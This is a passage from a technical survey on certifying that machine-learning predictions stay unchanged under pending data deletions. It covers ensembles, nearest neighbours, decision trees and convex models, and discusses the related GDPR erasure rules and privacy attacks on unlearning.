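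Neither argument covers STTU and DTTU, the two variants that release uncertified answers. In the experiments, up to 5% of answers could be uncertified. The deletion would leave many of these unchanged, but they include every answer it would change. The limit applies to the service as a whole, not to each person, so the few queries that someone may need to investigate a single deleted record would easily fit within it. Compared with SUTP and DUTP, releasing uncertified answers saved the provider very little retraining, reducing the number of retrained models from 412 to 399 on Purchase and from 476 to 474 on Imagenette. Hu and colleagues advise caution with this option and suggest either setting a very small limit or discarding such queries.

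**Confidence scores.** The assumption that attackers see only labels fails for many services. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, studies a service that returns a probability for every label. Suppose the ensemble of 20 reports its vote share as a confidence score, and label a now has 12 votes, or 60%. Updating the three affected models could leave it with 10 to 13 votes, so the score could end up anywhere from 50% to 65% while the predicted label stays the same.

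Such changes can reveal whether a particular record was in the original training data. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) presents an attack that infers this by comparing a model's scores before and after a deletion. On five real-world datasets, it often worked better than ordinary membership inference on the original model, and it still worked when the provider deleted several records together. Deleting promptly doesn't prevent the attack either, since an attacker may have saved the old scores before the request. But postponing the deletion gives attackers more time to collect those scores, including anyone who becomes interested only after hearing of the request. A provider that wants to show scores in the meantime could compute them from the unaffected models alone. In the example, *a* would then have 10 of 17 votes, or 59%.

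Scores can move much further than in this example. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who pose as ordinary data owners and delete selected examples of their own to distort a model's confidence in certain predictions without changing the predicted labels. They measured the damage by calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, deleting random examples left the error at 0.100, while the chosen deletions raised it to 0.338. For an ensemble of networks, it rose from 0.115 to 0.287. Deletions chosen using one unlearning method also distorted the confidence of models that used other methods, including SISA.

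This attack makes the scores less reliable but does not reveal anyone's data. A certificate for the label would not detect it, even though a doctor may act differently on "benign, 55%" than on "benign, 95%". The random deletions in the same study suggest that ordinary requests usually have a much smaller effect.

An attacker can also time the answers. If most answers arrive instantly and one takes several minutes, they can conclude that a deletion is pending and that the vote was too close to certify. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on a service with pending deletions.

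The closest evidence comes from multi-exit networks, which stop computing early when an input is easy. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) found that response times reveal how early the network stopped, and that this information makes membership inference more accurate. According to *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026), an observer can also infer the predicted label from the exit point and the response time.

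ERASER's delays should leak less than those of a multi-exit network, which depend on what the model has learned from its training data. In ERASER, whether a query passes the check depends only on how many models are affected and how the unaffected ones vote. The delay can therefore reveal that deletions are pending and roughly how many models they affect, but not what an affected model learned from the deleted data. The confidence filter against noisy queries is riskier, because if the provider computes confidence from all the models, the deleted data can influence which queries it refuses.

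Only some services need to hide that a deletion took place. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) counts an attack as successful if it identifies the deleted example, and its definition does not require hiding the fact that a deletion took place. A deletion-first service makes this fact even more obvious because it stops answering all queries during the deletion. In a service with few data owners, though, a slow answer might confirm that a particular person has asked to have their data deleted.

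### How long the law allows a deletion to wait

Under the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an organisation must erase personal data "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies, for instance when the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal basis for using the data. Hu and colleagues say that a queries-first policy breaks the law because the GDPR requires immediate erasure, but that is not the wording of Article 17.

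Under Article 12, an organisation must respond as soon as possible and within one month. It can extend this deadline by two months for complex or numerous requests if it informs the person. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, applies these limits to AI models. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), CNIL accepts that a provider may retrain periodically to handle several requests together, and mentions the amount of retraining as a possible reason for the extension.

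ERASER's delays are short by comparison. The whole Imagenette test, with its 500 deletions, covered about three days of requests. But the variants that postpone retraining set no deadline for it. They retrain only when queries fail the check, so a deletion could wait indefinitely if users keep sending easy queries. A provider that uses these variants needs to add a deadline.

Even meeting a one-month deadline may not always be enough, since the law requires erasure without undue delay. How that phrase applies in practice is partly unsettled. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a European Data Protection Board (EDPB) report on investigations by 32 national authorities, lists further guidance on the phrase as a possible next step for back-up copies. The EDPB also criticises organisations that cannot erase data immediately and take no measures to protect the people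 concerned in the meantime. It suggests anonymising the data if an organisation intends to comply but needs more time for the technical work.

A provider must still erase data when doing so would not change the model's answer, because the duty concerns the data and not the predictions. In a report that the EDPB commissioned but did not adopt as its position, Shrishak says that erasure covers both the training data and their influence on the model, and a certificate removes neither. While a provider waits for the next retraining, CNIL allows it to use filters that block the model from outputting someone's personal data, but says that these filters do not delete data from the model. The same reasoning applies to a certificate, which can at most make the wait less harmful.

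The provider can at least erase the stored record immediately, even though the model must wait for retraining. ERASER keeps each example marked for deletion, along with its shard number, until retraining. But the consistency check needs only the shard number, and retraining uses only the remaining data, so there is no technical reason to keep the example itself.

For some models, it is unclear whether the provider has to retrain at all. According to CNIL, people's rights extend to the model only if it contains personal data that someone could extract, and a provider may in principle refuse a request if retraining would be disproportionately expensive. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the view of legal scholars who argue that Article 17 entitles a person to demand full retraining. A provider with a sharded ensemble would find it harder to refuse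 on grounds of cost, since it has to retrain only one of its models to delete a record.

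## Nearest neighbours and decision trees

The certificate for a sharded ensemble must hold even if a model votes for any other label after losing a single example. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees are simple enough that we can work out how a deletion affects them, and the provider doesn't have to split its data into shards.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores its training examples. To classify a query, it finds the k stored examples closest to the query and predicts their most common label. Since k is the number of neighbours, m denotes the number of deletions in this section.

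A provider that knows which deletions are pending can check a nearest-neighbour prediction immediately by ignoring those examples when it searches for neighbours. If k is fixed, this gives exactly the retrained model's answer, because the model has no other parts to retrain. Certifying a prediction against any set of m deletions takes a little more work.

Suppose the ten training examples closest to a photograph have these labels, from nearest to farthest:

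cat, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat, dog, cat, dog, dog

With k = 5, "cat" wins by 4 votes to 1. If someone deletes the nearest cat, the sixth-nearest example, also a cat, takes its place, and the vote stays 4 to 1. After m deletions, the five examples that vote all come from the original 5 + m nearest, and the worst deletion for "cat" removes m cats from those 5 + m.

| Deletions (m) | Labels among the first 5 + m | Worst vote, cat to dog |
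|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cats, 1 dog | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 cats, 2 dogs | 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 6 cats, 2 dogs | 3 to 2 |
| 4 | 6 cats, 3 dogs | 2 to 3 |

The prediction therefore survives any three deletions but not any four. For a predicted label a and a rival b, let N_a and N_b be the numbers of examples with each label among the k + m nearest. The prediction survives any m deletions if, for every rival b,

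m ≤ N_a − N_b − t_b,

where t_b accounts for ties as before. Deleting an example with any label other than a would do less damage. Using fewer than m deletions wouldn't do more damage either, because the spare ones could always remove examples that were not going to vote. If the condition fails, deleting the m closest examples labelled a (or all of them, if there are fewer than m) changes the prediction. For a fixed k, the test is therefore complete as well as sound. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, use the same worst case in their certificate.

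Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, had proved a simpler condition, the same as for a sharded ensemble, that uses only the current vote. Because it also covers added and altered examples, it has to assume that every new neighbour votes for the rival. In the example, the margin is 3 and each change can reduce it by 2, so the condition certifies only one deletion.

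Jia and colleagues also study radius neighbours, where every example within a fixed distance of the query votes. Deleting one of these examples removes its vote without bringing in a new neighbour, so the margin shrinks by at most one. If only deletions matter, the prediction can withstand about twice as many as the general condition certifies. Deleting an example labelled "cat" also cannot overturn a prediction of "dog", so an attacker who targets queries with different answers has to divide the deletions between them. Using this fact to certify groups of queries together, Jia and colleagues raised certified accuracy, the share of test images guaranteed to keep a correct label, by 15.1% on MNIST for an attacker who can change 1,000 examples. This result does not identify which individual answers are safe.

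In most of their experiments, Jia and colleagues set k to 5,000, which allows margins in the thousands. A larger k makes the certificates stronger but lowers ordinary accuracy, because more distant examples vote. Better features improve both. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against 500 changes rose by 43.0% when they measured distances using features from CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million images with captions.

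All of these certificates assume that a deletion leaves the order of the remaining neighbours unchanged. This assumption fails if the provider rescales its inputs using averages over the training data, or trains the feature network on examples that people can ask to delete. Breaking ties between equally distant examples at random causes a similar problem, which Jia and colleagues avoid by ranking the examples with a hash function.

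### Deletions that change k

Providers usually choose k by cross-validation. They divide the training set into, say, ten groups, predict the labels of each group from the other nine, and keep the k that gives the fewest errors. According to Li and colleagues, this can take 30 minutes on MNIST, while a prediction takes less than a minute. Deletion is then no longer instant, because k has to be chosen again, and deleting an example far from the query can change the prediction by changing k. The theorem of Jia and colleagues does not cover this case.

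The simplest solution is to apply the test to every candidate value of k and require the same label each time. If the candidates in the photograph example are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the prediction stays "cat" after any one deletion for all of them. Two deletions can change it when k = 1, because deleting the two nearest cats leaves a dog as the nearest neighbour. The guarantee therefore covers one deletion instead of three, even though cross-validation might never choose k = 1.

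Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning*, first rule out some candidate values of k. According to the slides for their talk, *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, they bound how low and how high the cross-validation error for each k could be after the deletions. They then discard any k whose lowest possible error is above the highest possible error of some other k, since cross-validation could never choose it.

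Their 2023 method starts with the simple test over all candidates. If that fails, it searches for a set of deletions that changes the prediction. It tries only sets that remove enough of the query's neighbours, and for each set it recomputes only the cross-validation results that the deletion could affect. It returns a certificate, a counterexample, or neither if time runs out.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets after adding some randomly altered examples to them. The datasets include HAR, which contains smartphone recordings of human activities, and Letter, which contains printed letters.

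| Dataset and training examples | Deletions (m) | Certified by the margin condition | Certified by the 2022 method | Certified by the 2023 method | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, 135 | 3 | 0% | 73.3% | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| Digits, 1,617 | 16 | 0% | 80.6% | 80.0% | 19.0% |
| HAR, 9,784 | 97 | 0% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Letter, 18,999 | 190 | 0% | 5.5% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 180 | 61.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 23.0% |
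| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 150 | 10.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% |

The 2023 method certified almost no predictions that the 2022 method had missed, except on the tiny Iris dataset. It also provided evidence that nearly all of the uncertified predictions could change. A provider that only wants certificates therefore loses little by using the 2022 method, which took about a second per query, compared with 4 to 558 seconds for the 2023 method.

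The low figure for Letter is less surprising given how few examples each class has. Each of the 26 letters has about 730 training examples, so 190 deletions could remove a quarter of one letter's examples, all of them close to the query. On MNIST, 180 deletions would remove only about 3% of one digit's examples.

### Running a tree learner on many datasets at once

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether a value is at most 10, and predicts the most common label among the training examples with the same results. The learning algorithm chooses the tests one at a time, scoring each candidate by how mixed the labels are on the two sides and taking the one with the lowest score. If two candidates have similar scores, deleting one training example can change which is chosen, and every later test on that branch may then change as well.

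A known deletion is again easy to check. The provider can rerun the learner on the remaining data but build only the branch that the query follows. In a tree of depth four, the learner then chooses at most four splits, compared with up to 15 for the whole tree.

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, build a single branch too, but for all possible deletions at once. Their tool, Antidote, runs the learner on a pair (T, m), which represents every dataset that results from removing up to m examples from T. For 1,000 examples and ten deletions, there are about 10^23 such datasets. The tool works as follows:

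1. For every possible split, compute a lowest and a highest score that hold whichever m examples are missing.
2. Discard a split if its lowest score is above the highest score of another split, since the learner could never choose it.
3. For each remaining split, keep only the training examples on the query's side. Continue to allow for m deletions, because all of them might be on that side.
4. Repeat until the tree reaches its maximum depth. Then bound each label's share of the examples that are left, and certify the prediction if the same label is sure to win in every case.

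The learner is deterministic except when splits or labels tie. Antidote considers every way of breaking a tie, so its certificates do not depend on a random seed.

Drews and colleagues illustrate the method with 13 examples that have a single numerical feature, x. The examples at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. Each side of a split adds 2wb/(w + b) to the split's score, where w and b are the numbers of white and black examples on that side. The split x ≤ 10 puts seven white and two black examples on the left and only black ones on the right, so its score is 28/9 ≈ 3.11. The score for x ≤ 4 is 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. The learner chooses x ≤ 10, which has the lower score, and labels a query at x = 5 "white".

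If we now allow one deletion, there are few enough examples to work out the true range of each score and compare it with the range from Antidote's formulas.

| Split | Score now | True range after at most one deletion | Range from Antidote's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 | 3.11 | 1.75 to 3.11 | 1.50 to 3.94 |
| x ≤ 4 | 6.40 | 5.50 to 6.40 | 3.57 to 8.97 |

The true ranges are far apart, so no single deletion could make the learner choose x ≤ 4. Antidote's ranges overlap because its formulas let the size of a group and the share of each label vary independently, and allow for the one deletion on both sides of the split, so Antidote must keep x ≤ 4 as a possible choice. That split groups the query with four white and four black examples, where one deletion could decide the label. Antidote therefore cannot certify the prediction, even though no single deletion would change it.

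With more data, the same formulas work well. If there were ten copies of each example and still only one deletion, the score for x ≤ 10 would be between 29.5 and 31.8, and no other split could score below 40.4, so Antidote would keep only x ≤ 10. At least 69 of the 89 examples remaining on the query's side of the split would be white, which certifies the prediction.

### How many tree predictions Antidote could prove

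Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on Iris, two tumour datasets, and two versions of a task that uses 13,007 MNIST images to tell ones from sevens. One version uses greyscale pixels and the other uses only black and white. They gave each proof up to an hour on a machine with 160 GB of memory. For the MNIST tasks, they tried to certify 100 test images.

With greyscale pixels and trees of depth two, which were 97.6% accurate, Antidote proved that 38 of the 100 predictions would stay the same after any 64 deletions, about 0.5% of the training set. The proofs took about 800 seconds on average and covered more than 10^174 possible datasets. For one image of a seven, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that no 192 deletions would change the predicted label. These results show that some predictions are very stable even though the tree itself may not be.

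When several splits remain possible, Antidote can follow each one separately or merge them into one case. Merging saves time and memory but can lose a lot of information. In an example from Drews and colleagues, a query at x = 4 reaches a group of nine examples, one of which may be missing. The learner might split at x ≤ 3 or at x ≤ 4. Either split groups the query with five examples, but the two groups differ. The merged case must cover both groups, so it contains all nine examples and allows for five deletions.

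On black-and-white images with trees of depth three and 64 deletions, Antidote certified 52 predictions when it kept the cases separate, taking 32 seconds and 1,650 MB of memory on average. When it merged them, it certified 15 but took 0.7 seconds and used 150 MB.

The number of separate cases can multiply at every level of the tree. For the same images and 64 deletions, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds at depth one to 0.5 at depth two, 32 at depth three and 933 at depth four. At depth four with 128 deletions, every attempt with separate cases ran out of time, while the merged version certified one prediction. Accuracy rose only from 95.7% at depth one to 98.3% at depth four. According to *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023), four poisoned examples are often enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy of ordinary depth-four trees to zero.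 Antidote doesn't look for counterexamples, so a failed proof doesn't show whether the prediction could change.

Features with many possible values also make verification harder, because the learner usually places a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the data. If the values include 3, 4 and 7, one possible threshold is 5.5, but deleting the example at 4 moves it to 5. A query at 5.2 then changes sides, although the split separates the remaining examples as before. Antidote represents each threshold as a range and follows both branches when the query falls inside it. With greyscale pixels and trees of depth three, every proof attempt that kept the cases separate ran out of time, even when Antidote allowed for only 0.05% of the examples (about six images) to be missing.

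### Forests, boosted trees and other kinds of change

A random forest takes a vote among many trees. The vote count for sharded ensembles applies to it only if each example influences few of the trees. In an ordinary forest, an example can influence many trees, so deleting it might change any of their votes.

Research on forests has instead focused on making known deletions fast. DaRE forests, which Mercuri and colleagues describe in their survey, delete examples exactly. They store enough counts at each node to rescore the possible splits without rereading the data, and they choose some splits near the top of each tree at random so that those splits rarely depend on the deleted example.

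*DynFrs* (2024) uses trees that consider only about 5 to 20 random thresholds per feature, while an ordinary tree might consider more than 100,000. With fewer candidates, the best split is more likely to stay the same after a deletion, and the system can check this quickly from stored counts. However, if the deleted example had the highest or lowest value of a feature at a node, the system may have to draw new random thresholds there. A provider could use the same counts to check a query before deleting the example. If the best split stays the same at every node on the query's path, only the label counts at the end of the path can change.

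HedgeCut comes closer to a deletion budget. During training, it identifies which splits would survive a small number of deletions and prepares alternative subtrees for the others, according to a survey by Xu and colleagues. This protects the structure of the tree but not its predictions, since a deletion can still change which label is most common in a leaf.

Boosted trees are harder to certify because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so a change in the first tree can affect all the rest. *SecureCut* (2023) builds boosted trees whose splits should keep using the same features after a small deletion. It does not guarantee that the predictions match those of a retrained model. On a credit dataset with 5% of the examples deleted, its accuracy was 89.0% and the retrained model's was 87.4%, so the two must have disagreed on some predictions.

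Other work extends the certificates to different changes in the data. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) generalises Antidote's approach so that users can specify the kind of bias the training data might contain. It still covers deletion, because it starts from the case where some training examples may be fake and the prediction has to be the same without them. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, consider training data in which members of a minority group have systematically wrong labels. Their certificates do not cover deletion, because a wrongly labelled example stays in the data and still counts in the vote.

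Some recent papers on the "robustness" of trees keep the training data fixed. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) is about small changes to the query, and *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) perturbs the probabilities that a forest has already learned. A deletion can also make the learner choose different splits, which neither analysis accounts for.

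## Linear and other convex models: bounding the new optimum

Decision trees are hard to certify because deleting one example can make the learner switch to a different split. Many linear models cannot change so abruptly. Training them minimises an objective with a single lowest point, and a provider can calculate an upper bound on how far a deletion moves that point without finding the new one.

### How far the optimum can move

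A linear classifier represents an input as a list of numbers x, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of this score, x·w, decides between two labels. Logistic regression, a standard method of this kind, chooses the weights w that minimise

F(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓ_i(w) is the loss (a measure of error) on training example i, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength.

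Each loss is convex, meaning its graph never curves downward. The penalty adds upward curvature λ in every direction, so the whole objective is strongly convex with constant λ. It cannot have two lowest points, because it would be even lower halfway between them.

The gradient of the objective is the vector of its slopes, and it is zero at the optimum. Suppose a provider deletes a set R of examples and still divides the sum by the original n. The gradient of the new objective at the old optimum w is then

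g = −(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ_i(w), summed over the deleted examples,

because the full sum gave zero. The provider needs only the deleted examples to compute g. At the new optimum w′ the new gradient is zero, and strong convexity requires that

λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ g·(w − w′).

The right-hand side is at most ‖g‖ times ‖w − w′‖, so

‖w − w′‖ ≤ ‖g‖/λ.

The score of a query x can change by at most ‖x‖ times this distance. The label therefore stays the same if

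|x·w| > ‖x‖‖g‖/λ.

For example, a model might have 1,000 training examples and λ = 0.01, and give a score of 0.3 to a query with ‖x‖ = 1. If each deleted example has a loss gradient of length 0.8 and these gradients all point the same way, three deletions give ‖g‖ = 0.0024. The score can then change by at most 0.24, so the label cannot change. Four deletions raise the limit to 0.32, which exceeds the score, so the bound no longer guarantees the label.

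If no training example has a loss gradient longer than 0.8, this prediction has a deletion budget of three. A ball of radius 0.24 around w then contains the reachable parameters, meaning every w′ that training could end at after any three deletions. A provider that knows which deletions are pending can get a tighter bound by adding up their actual gradients. If those gradients were at right angles to one another, the certificate would cover 14 deletions.

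*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* derives its budget K from a similar limit on the change in score. Its classifier trains only on examples whose labels it has requested, and the guarantee covers its predictions for the other examples.

Unlike a vote count, the certificate also bounds the model's confidence. Logistic regression converts a score of 0.3 into a probability of 57%. After any three deletions, the score would be between 0.06 and 0.54, so the probability would be between 51% and 63%.

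### A ball half the size

The argument above discards some information about the direction in which the optimum moves. Completing the square in the strong-convexity inequality gives

‖w′ − (w − g/(2λ))‖ ≤ ‖g‖/(2λ).

The new optimum is therefore in a ball with half the radius, centred a short way downhill from w. For a positive score, the lowest possible new value is

x·w − (x·g + ‖x‖‖g‖)/(2λ).

If g points in the same direction as x, this is no better than before. If they are at right angles, the possible drop is half as large, and the certificate in the example covers seven aligned deletions instead of three. If they point in opposite directions, the score cannot fall.

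*Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification* (Okumura, Suzuki and Takeuchi, 2015) uses this bound for additions and deletions. The amount of computation needed depends on the number of changed examples, not on the size of the training set.

They divide the new sum by the number of remaining examples, n′, instead of the original n. This slightly changes the balance between loss and penalty, and the gradient becomes

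g = −(1/n′) Σ (∇ℓ_i(w) + λw), summed over the deleted examples.

A certificate has to use the same convention as the retraining. In the example, if ‖w‖ = 5, the change in convention raises the limit for three deletions from 0.24 to at most 0.256, which is still safe.

### How many labels the bounds settle

Okumura and colleagues tested the bounds on logistic regression by changing up to 1% of the training examples. They compared the time taken to compute the bounds with the time taken by an efficient update starting from the old weights. The table shows their results for λ = 0.01.

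| Dataset | Training examples | Labels settled, 0.01% changed | Labels settled, 1% changed | Time for bounds, 1% changed | Time for update, 1% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 32,561 | 99.63% | 96.54% | 0.0006 s | 0.088 s |
| ijcnn | 49,990 | 100% | 100% | 0.003 s | 0.137 s |
| cod-rna | 59,535 | 99.97% | 99.86% | 0.006 s | 0.196 s |
| kdd2010 | over 8 million | 99.99% | 99.87% | 0.35 s | 167 s |

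These shares are high partly because the gradients of randomly chosen examples tend to cancel. Averaged over the whole training set, ∇ℓ_i(w) + λw is exactly zero, so for random deletions ‖g‖ grows roughly with the square root of their number. On kdd2010, the average width of the bounds on the weights grew about 3.2 times with each tenfold increase in changed examples, close to the expected factor of √10. If people coordinated their deletions so that the gradients were aligned, the width would grow tenfold. The table therefore provides little evidence about budgets that must hold for any set of deletions.

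The regularisation was also fairly strong. The tests of label changes used λ from 0.01 to 1, whereas Okumura and colleagues searched values down to about 0.000001 when they selected models by cross-validation.

Hanada, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Low-Rank Update*, reach a bound by a different route. Each training problem of this type has a dual, a companion maximisation problem whose value never exceeds the training objective. Evaluating the dual at any permitted point gives a lower limit on the new minimum. If G is the gap between this limit and the new objective at the old weights, strong convexity implies that

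‖w − w′‖ ≤ √(2G/λ).

For logistic regression with the squared penalty, G equals ‖g‖²/(2λ) if the provider reuses the old dual solution, so the radius is again ‖g‖/λ. Okumura and colleagues' ball is smaller in this case. The dual approach is more general because it also covers removed features and losses that are not differentiable everywhere, such as that of the standard support vector machine.

Hanada and colleagues tested their method on leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each training example in turn and predicts its label from the others. They retrained only when the bound did not determine the predicted label. The table gives the range in how many predictions the bound determined for λ from about 0.001 to 1, and the running times for λ = 1.

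| Dataset | Examples | Features | Predictions settled | Time, retraining for every example | Time with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arcene | 200 | 9,961 | 52–57% | 107 s | 38 s |
| dexter | 600 | 11,035 | 93% | 401 s | 28 s |
| gisette | 6,000 | 4,955 | 94–97% | 18,839 s | 744 s |

Computing the bounds for all 6,000 gisette examples took 0.7 seconds, so nearly all the remaining time is spent retraining for the examples the bounds didn't settle. Leave-one-out is a hard test because the query is the deleted example itself. In logistic regression, an example's loss gradient lies along its own feature vector, so deleting it changes its own score more than the score of a query with the same norm but a different direction. Ordinary queries should therefore be easier to settle.

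### Training that stops short of the optimum

The derivation assumes that w is exactly optimal, but training programs stop once the gradient is small enough. The inequality holds around any point, so the provider can still use it if g is the full gradient of the new objective at the current weights, including the gradient left over from training.

The retrained model will also stop short of its optimum. If retraining stops when its gradient has length τ or less, its weights are within τ/λ of w′. The label is then safe if

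|x·w| > ‖x‖(‖g‖ + τ)/λ.

Suppose both training runs in the example stop at a gradient of length 0.001. Each may add 0.1 to the possible change in score, which reduces the deletion budget from three to one. Stopping at 0.00001 would add 0.002 in total and leave the budget at three.

With this correction, the certificate covers any optimiser, starting point or order of the data, as long as retraining reaches the required accuracy.

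Because the inequality can be applied around any point, the provider can also use it for queries that the first test doesn't decide. The provider can start optimising on the remaining data and repeat the test with the latest weights and gradient. The ball shrinks as the gradient does, so the test eventually determines every label unless the new score is exactly zero. Okumura and colleagues used this to speed up a search for the best of 21 values of λ on 16,100 examples. Retraining for every left-out example took 25,197 seconds, using the bounds first took 10,564, and also stopping each retraining early took 1,219. Each repeated test requires a gradient over all the remaining data, so it takes far more computation than the first test.

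### Ridge regression has an exact formula

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ‖w‖². Its objective is exactly quadratic, so the provider can calculate the new optimum directly. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and let A = XᵀX + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Write e_i for the error y_i − x_i·w on example i, and define its leverage as h_i = x_iᵀA⁻¹x_i. After deleting example i, the prediction for a query x is

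x·w − (xᵀA⁻¹x_i) e_i/(1 − h_i).

The error on the deleted example itself therefore grows from e_i to e_i/(1 − h_i). An example with high leverage strongly influences its own prediction, so deleting it changes that prediction a lot.

The film site's average is the simplest case, with one weight, every input equal to 1 and λ = 0. With ten ratings, A is 10 and each leverage is 0.1. The deleted rating of 0.9 has an error of 0.3, so the new average is 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.3/(1 − 0.1) = 0.567, as before.

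The formula extends to several deletions by replacing 1 − h_i with a small matrix. According to Hanada and colleagues, this update takes time proportional to d² for each deleted example, where d is the number of features, while refitting the model takes time proportional to nd² + d³. A provider can therefore check a known list of deletions exactly, using the sign of the new score if the model is a classifier, but for a deletion budget it would have to try every possible set or use a bound.

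### How close a Newton step comes

Logistic regression has no such formula, but its objective is nearly quadratic close to the optimum. A Newton step fits a quadratic to the new objective at the old weights and moves to the minimum of that quadratic. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that one step gives the exact answer for ridge regression. For other models, one step leaves an error.

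Earlier limits on this error assumed strong convexity everywhere. Rubinstein and Hopkins require it only near the Newton step, together with a curvature that does not change too quickly there. For logistic regression on random Gaussian data, with k deletions and d features both far below √n, they prove that the average error in the weights is proportional to

kd/n²

up to logarithmic factors. For the worst set of k deletions, it is proportional to (k² + kd)/n². Their lower bounds match, so no better analysis could improve these rates. A cheaper influence estimate, which reuses the curvature from before the deletion, is less accurate when d is much larger than k.

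Many models have about as many features as training examples, and older theory doesn't give useful error bounds for them. One widely used bound assumes that each example's loss is strongly convex by a fixed amount. *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the penalty's curvature is divided among the n examples, so each example's share shrinks like 1/n. Substituting this share into the bound makes the bound grow with n, although the actual error shrinks.

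In simulations of logistic regression with a single deletion, Zou and colleagues found that the error scaled as n^−0.5 after one Newton step and n^−1.5 after two. They also deleted up to 400 of 25,000 film reviews, each represented by 12,610 word features. The error grew linearly with the number of deletions after one step and quadratically after two. The bounds in their theorems grow faster in both cases, so they are probably not tight.

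Zou and colleagues conclude that unlearning in this regime needs at least two steps, but Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* that one is enough. The latter attribute the disagreement to the statistical guarantee each paper uses, which determines how much noise the provider must add to hide the remaining difference. A provider that only checks whether a label changes adds no noise, so one step is enough if the remaining error in the score is smaller than the score.

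Errors can also build up when each update starts from the approximate result of the previous one. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, study this when deletions can add up to a fixed fraction of the dataset. One step per deletion is enough if the provider keeps its weights without the added noise and wants a guarantee for each released model separately. The strictest of their four settings requires three steps per deletion. They avoid inverting a large matrix by solving for each step approximately, with a tolerance small enough to preserve the guarantee.

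None of these rates can certify a particular prediction, because they describe how errors scale on typical random data, often with unknown constants. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) sharpens the analysis of one Newton step, but its results concern average loss on new data, which also does not show whether a given label changed.

The provider can obtain a certificate by computing the gradient after the step. Shang and colleagues use this as a stopping test and continue optimising if the gradient is still too large. In the earlier example, four deletions gave a gradient of length 0.0032 and a possible change of 0.32, which was too large. If a Newton step reduced the gradient to 0.0001, the updated score would be within 0.01 of the retrained one, so both would have the same sign unless the updated score was within 0.01 of zero.

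### When the bound is too loose or does not apply

In the first bound, each deletion can change the score by up to ‖x‖ times the length of the deleted example's gradient, divided by λn. Reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.001 in the example would raise the limit for a single deletion from 0.08 to 0.8 if the gradients stayed the same. In practice the gradients usually shrink, because a less regularised model fits its training examples more closely. This may be why, when Hanada and colleagues reduced λ about a thousandfold on gisette, the share of unsettled predictions rose only from 2.9% to 5.7%.

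The bound is also pessimistic because λ includes only the curvature from the penalty and omits the curvature from the data. The provider cannot just use the total curvature at w, since the logistic loss flattens out further away. It would have to show that the curvature stays high all the way to the new optimum, the kind of local condition Rubinstein and Hopkins use.

The gap between the certificate's bound and the typical change in a score widens as the number of features grows. The certificate allows for a query that points exactly along the change in the weights, but a query in a random direction is almost at right angles to it. With 10,000 features, a change in the weights of length 0.08 would typically change such a query's score by about 0.0008, while the certificate has to allow for 0.08. In the simulations of Zou and colleagues, the change in the weights after one deletion did not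 shrink as the dataset and the number of features grew together. Most labels could therefore become less likely to change as both grow, while the certificate's bound would not get tighter.

Some common training choices violate the assumptions. Many programs leave the intercept, a constant added to every score, out of the penalty. The objective may then have no guaranteed curvature with respect to the intercept, so the provider has to penalise it too or find another bound. Choosing λ again by cross-validation after a deletion causes the same problem as re-choosing the number of neighbours, because the new model may minimise a different objective.

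As with nearest neighbours, the certificate fails if the features depend on data that people can delete. In their nonlinear experiments, for example, Okumura and colleagues described each input by its similarity to 100 randomly chosen training examples. Deleting one of those 100 would require replacing a feature, which changes the training problem for all the other examples, and the bound does not account for this.

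A linear classifier on top of a pretrained neural network avoids the problem if people can ask for deletions only from the classifier's own training data. If the deleted examples were also used to train the network, no bound on the last layer alone could certify the prediction.

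## Neural networks: bounding every model that training could have reached

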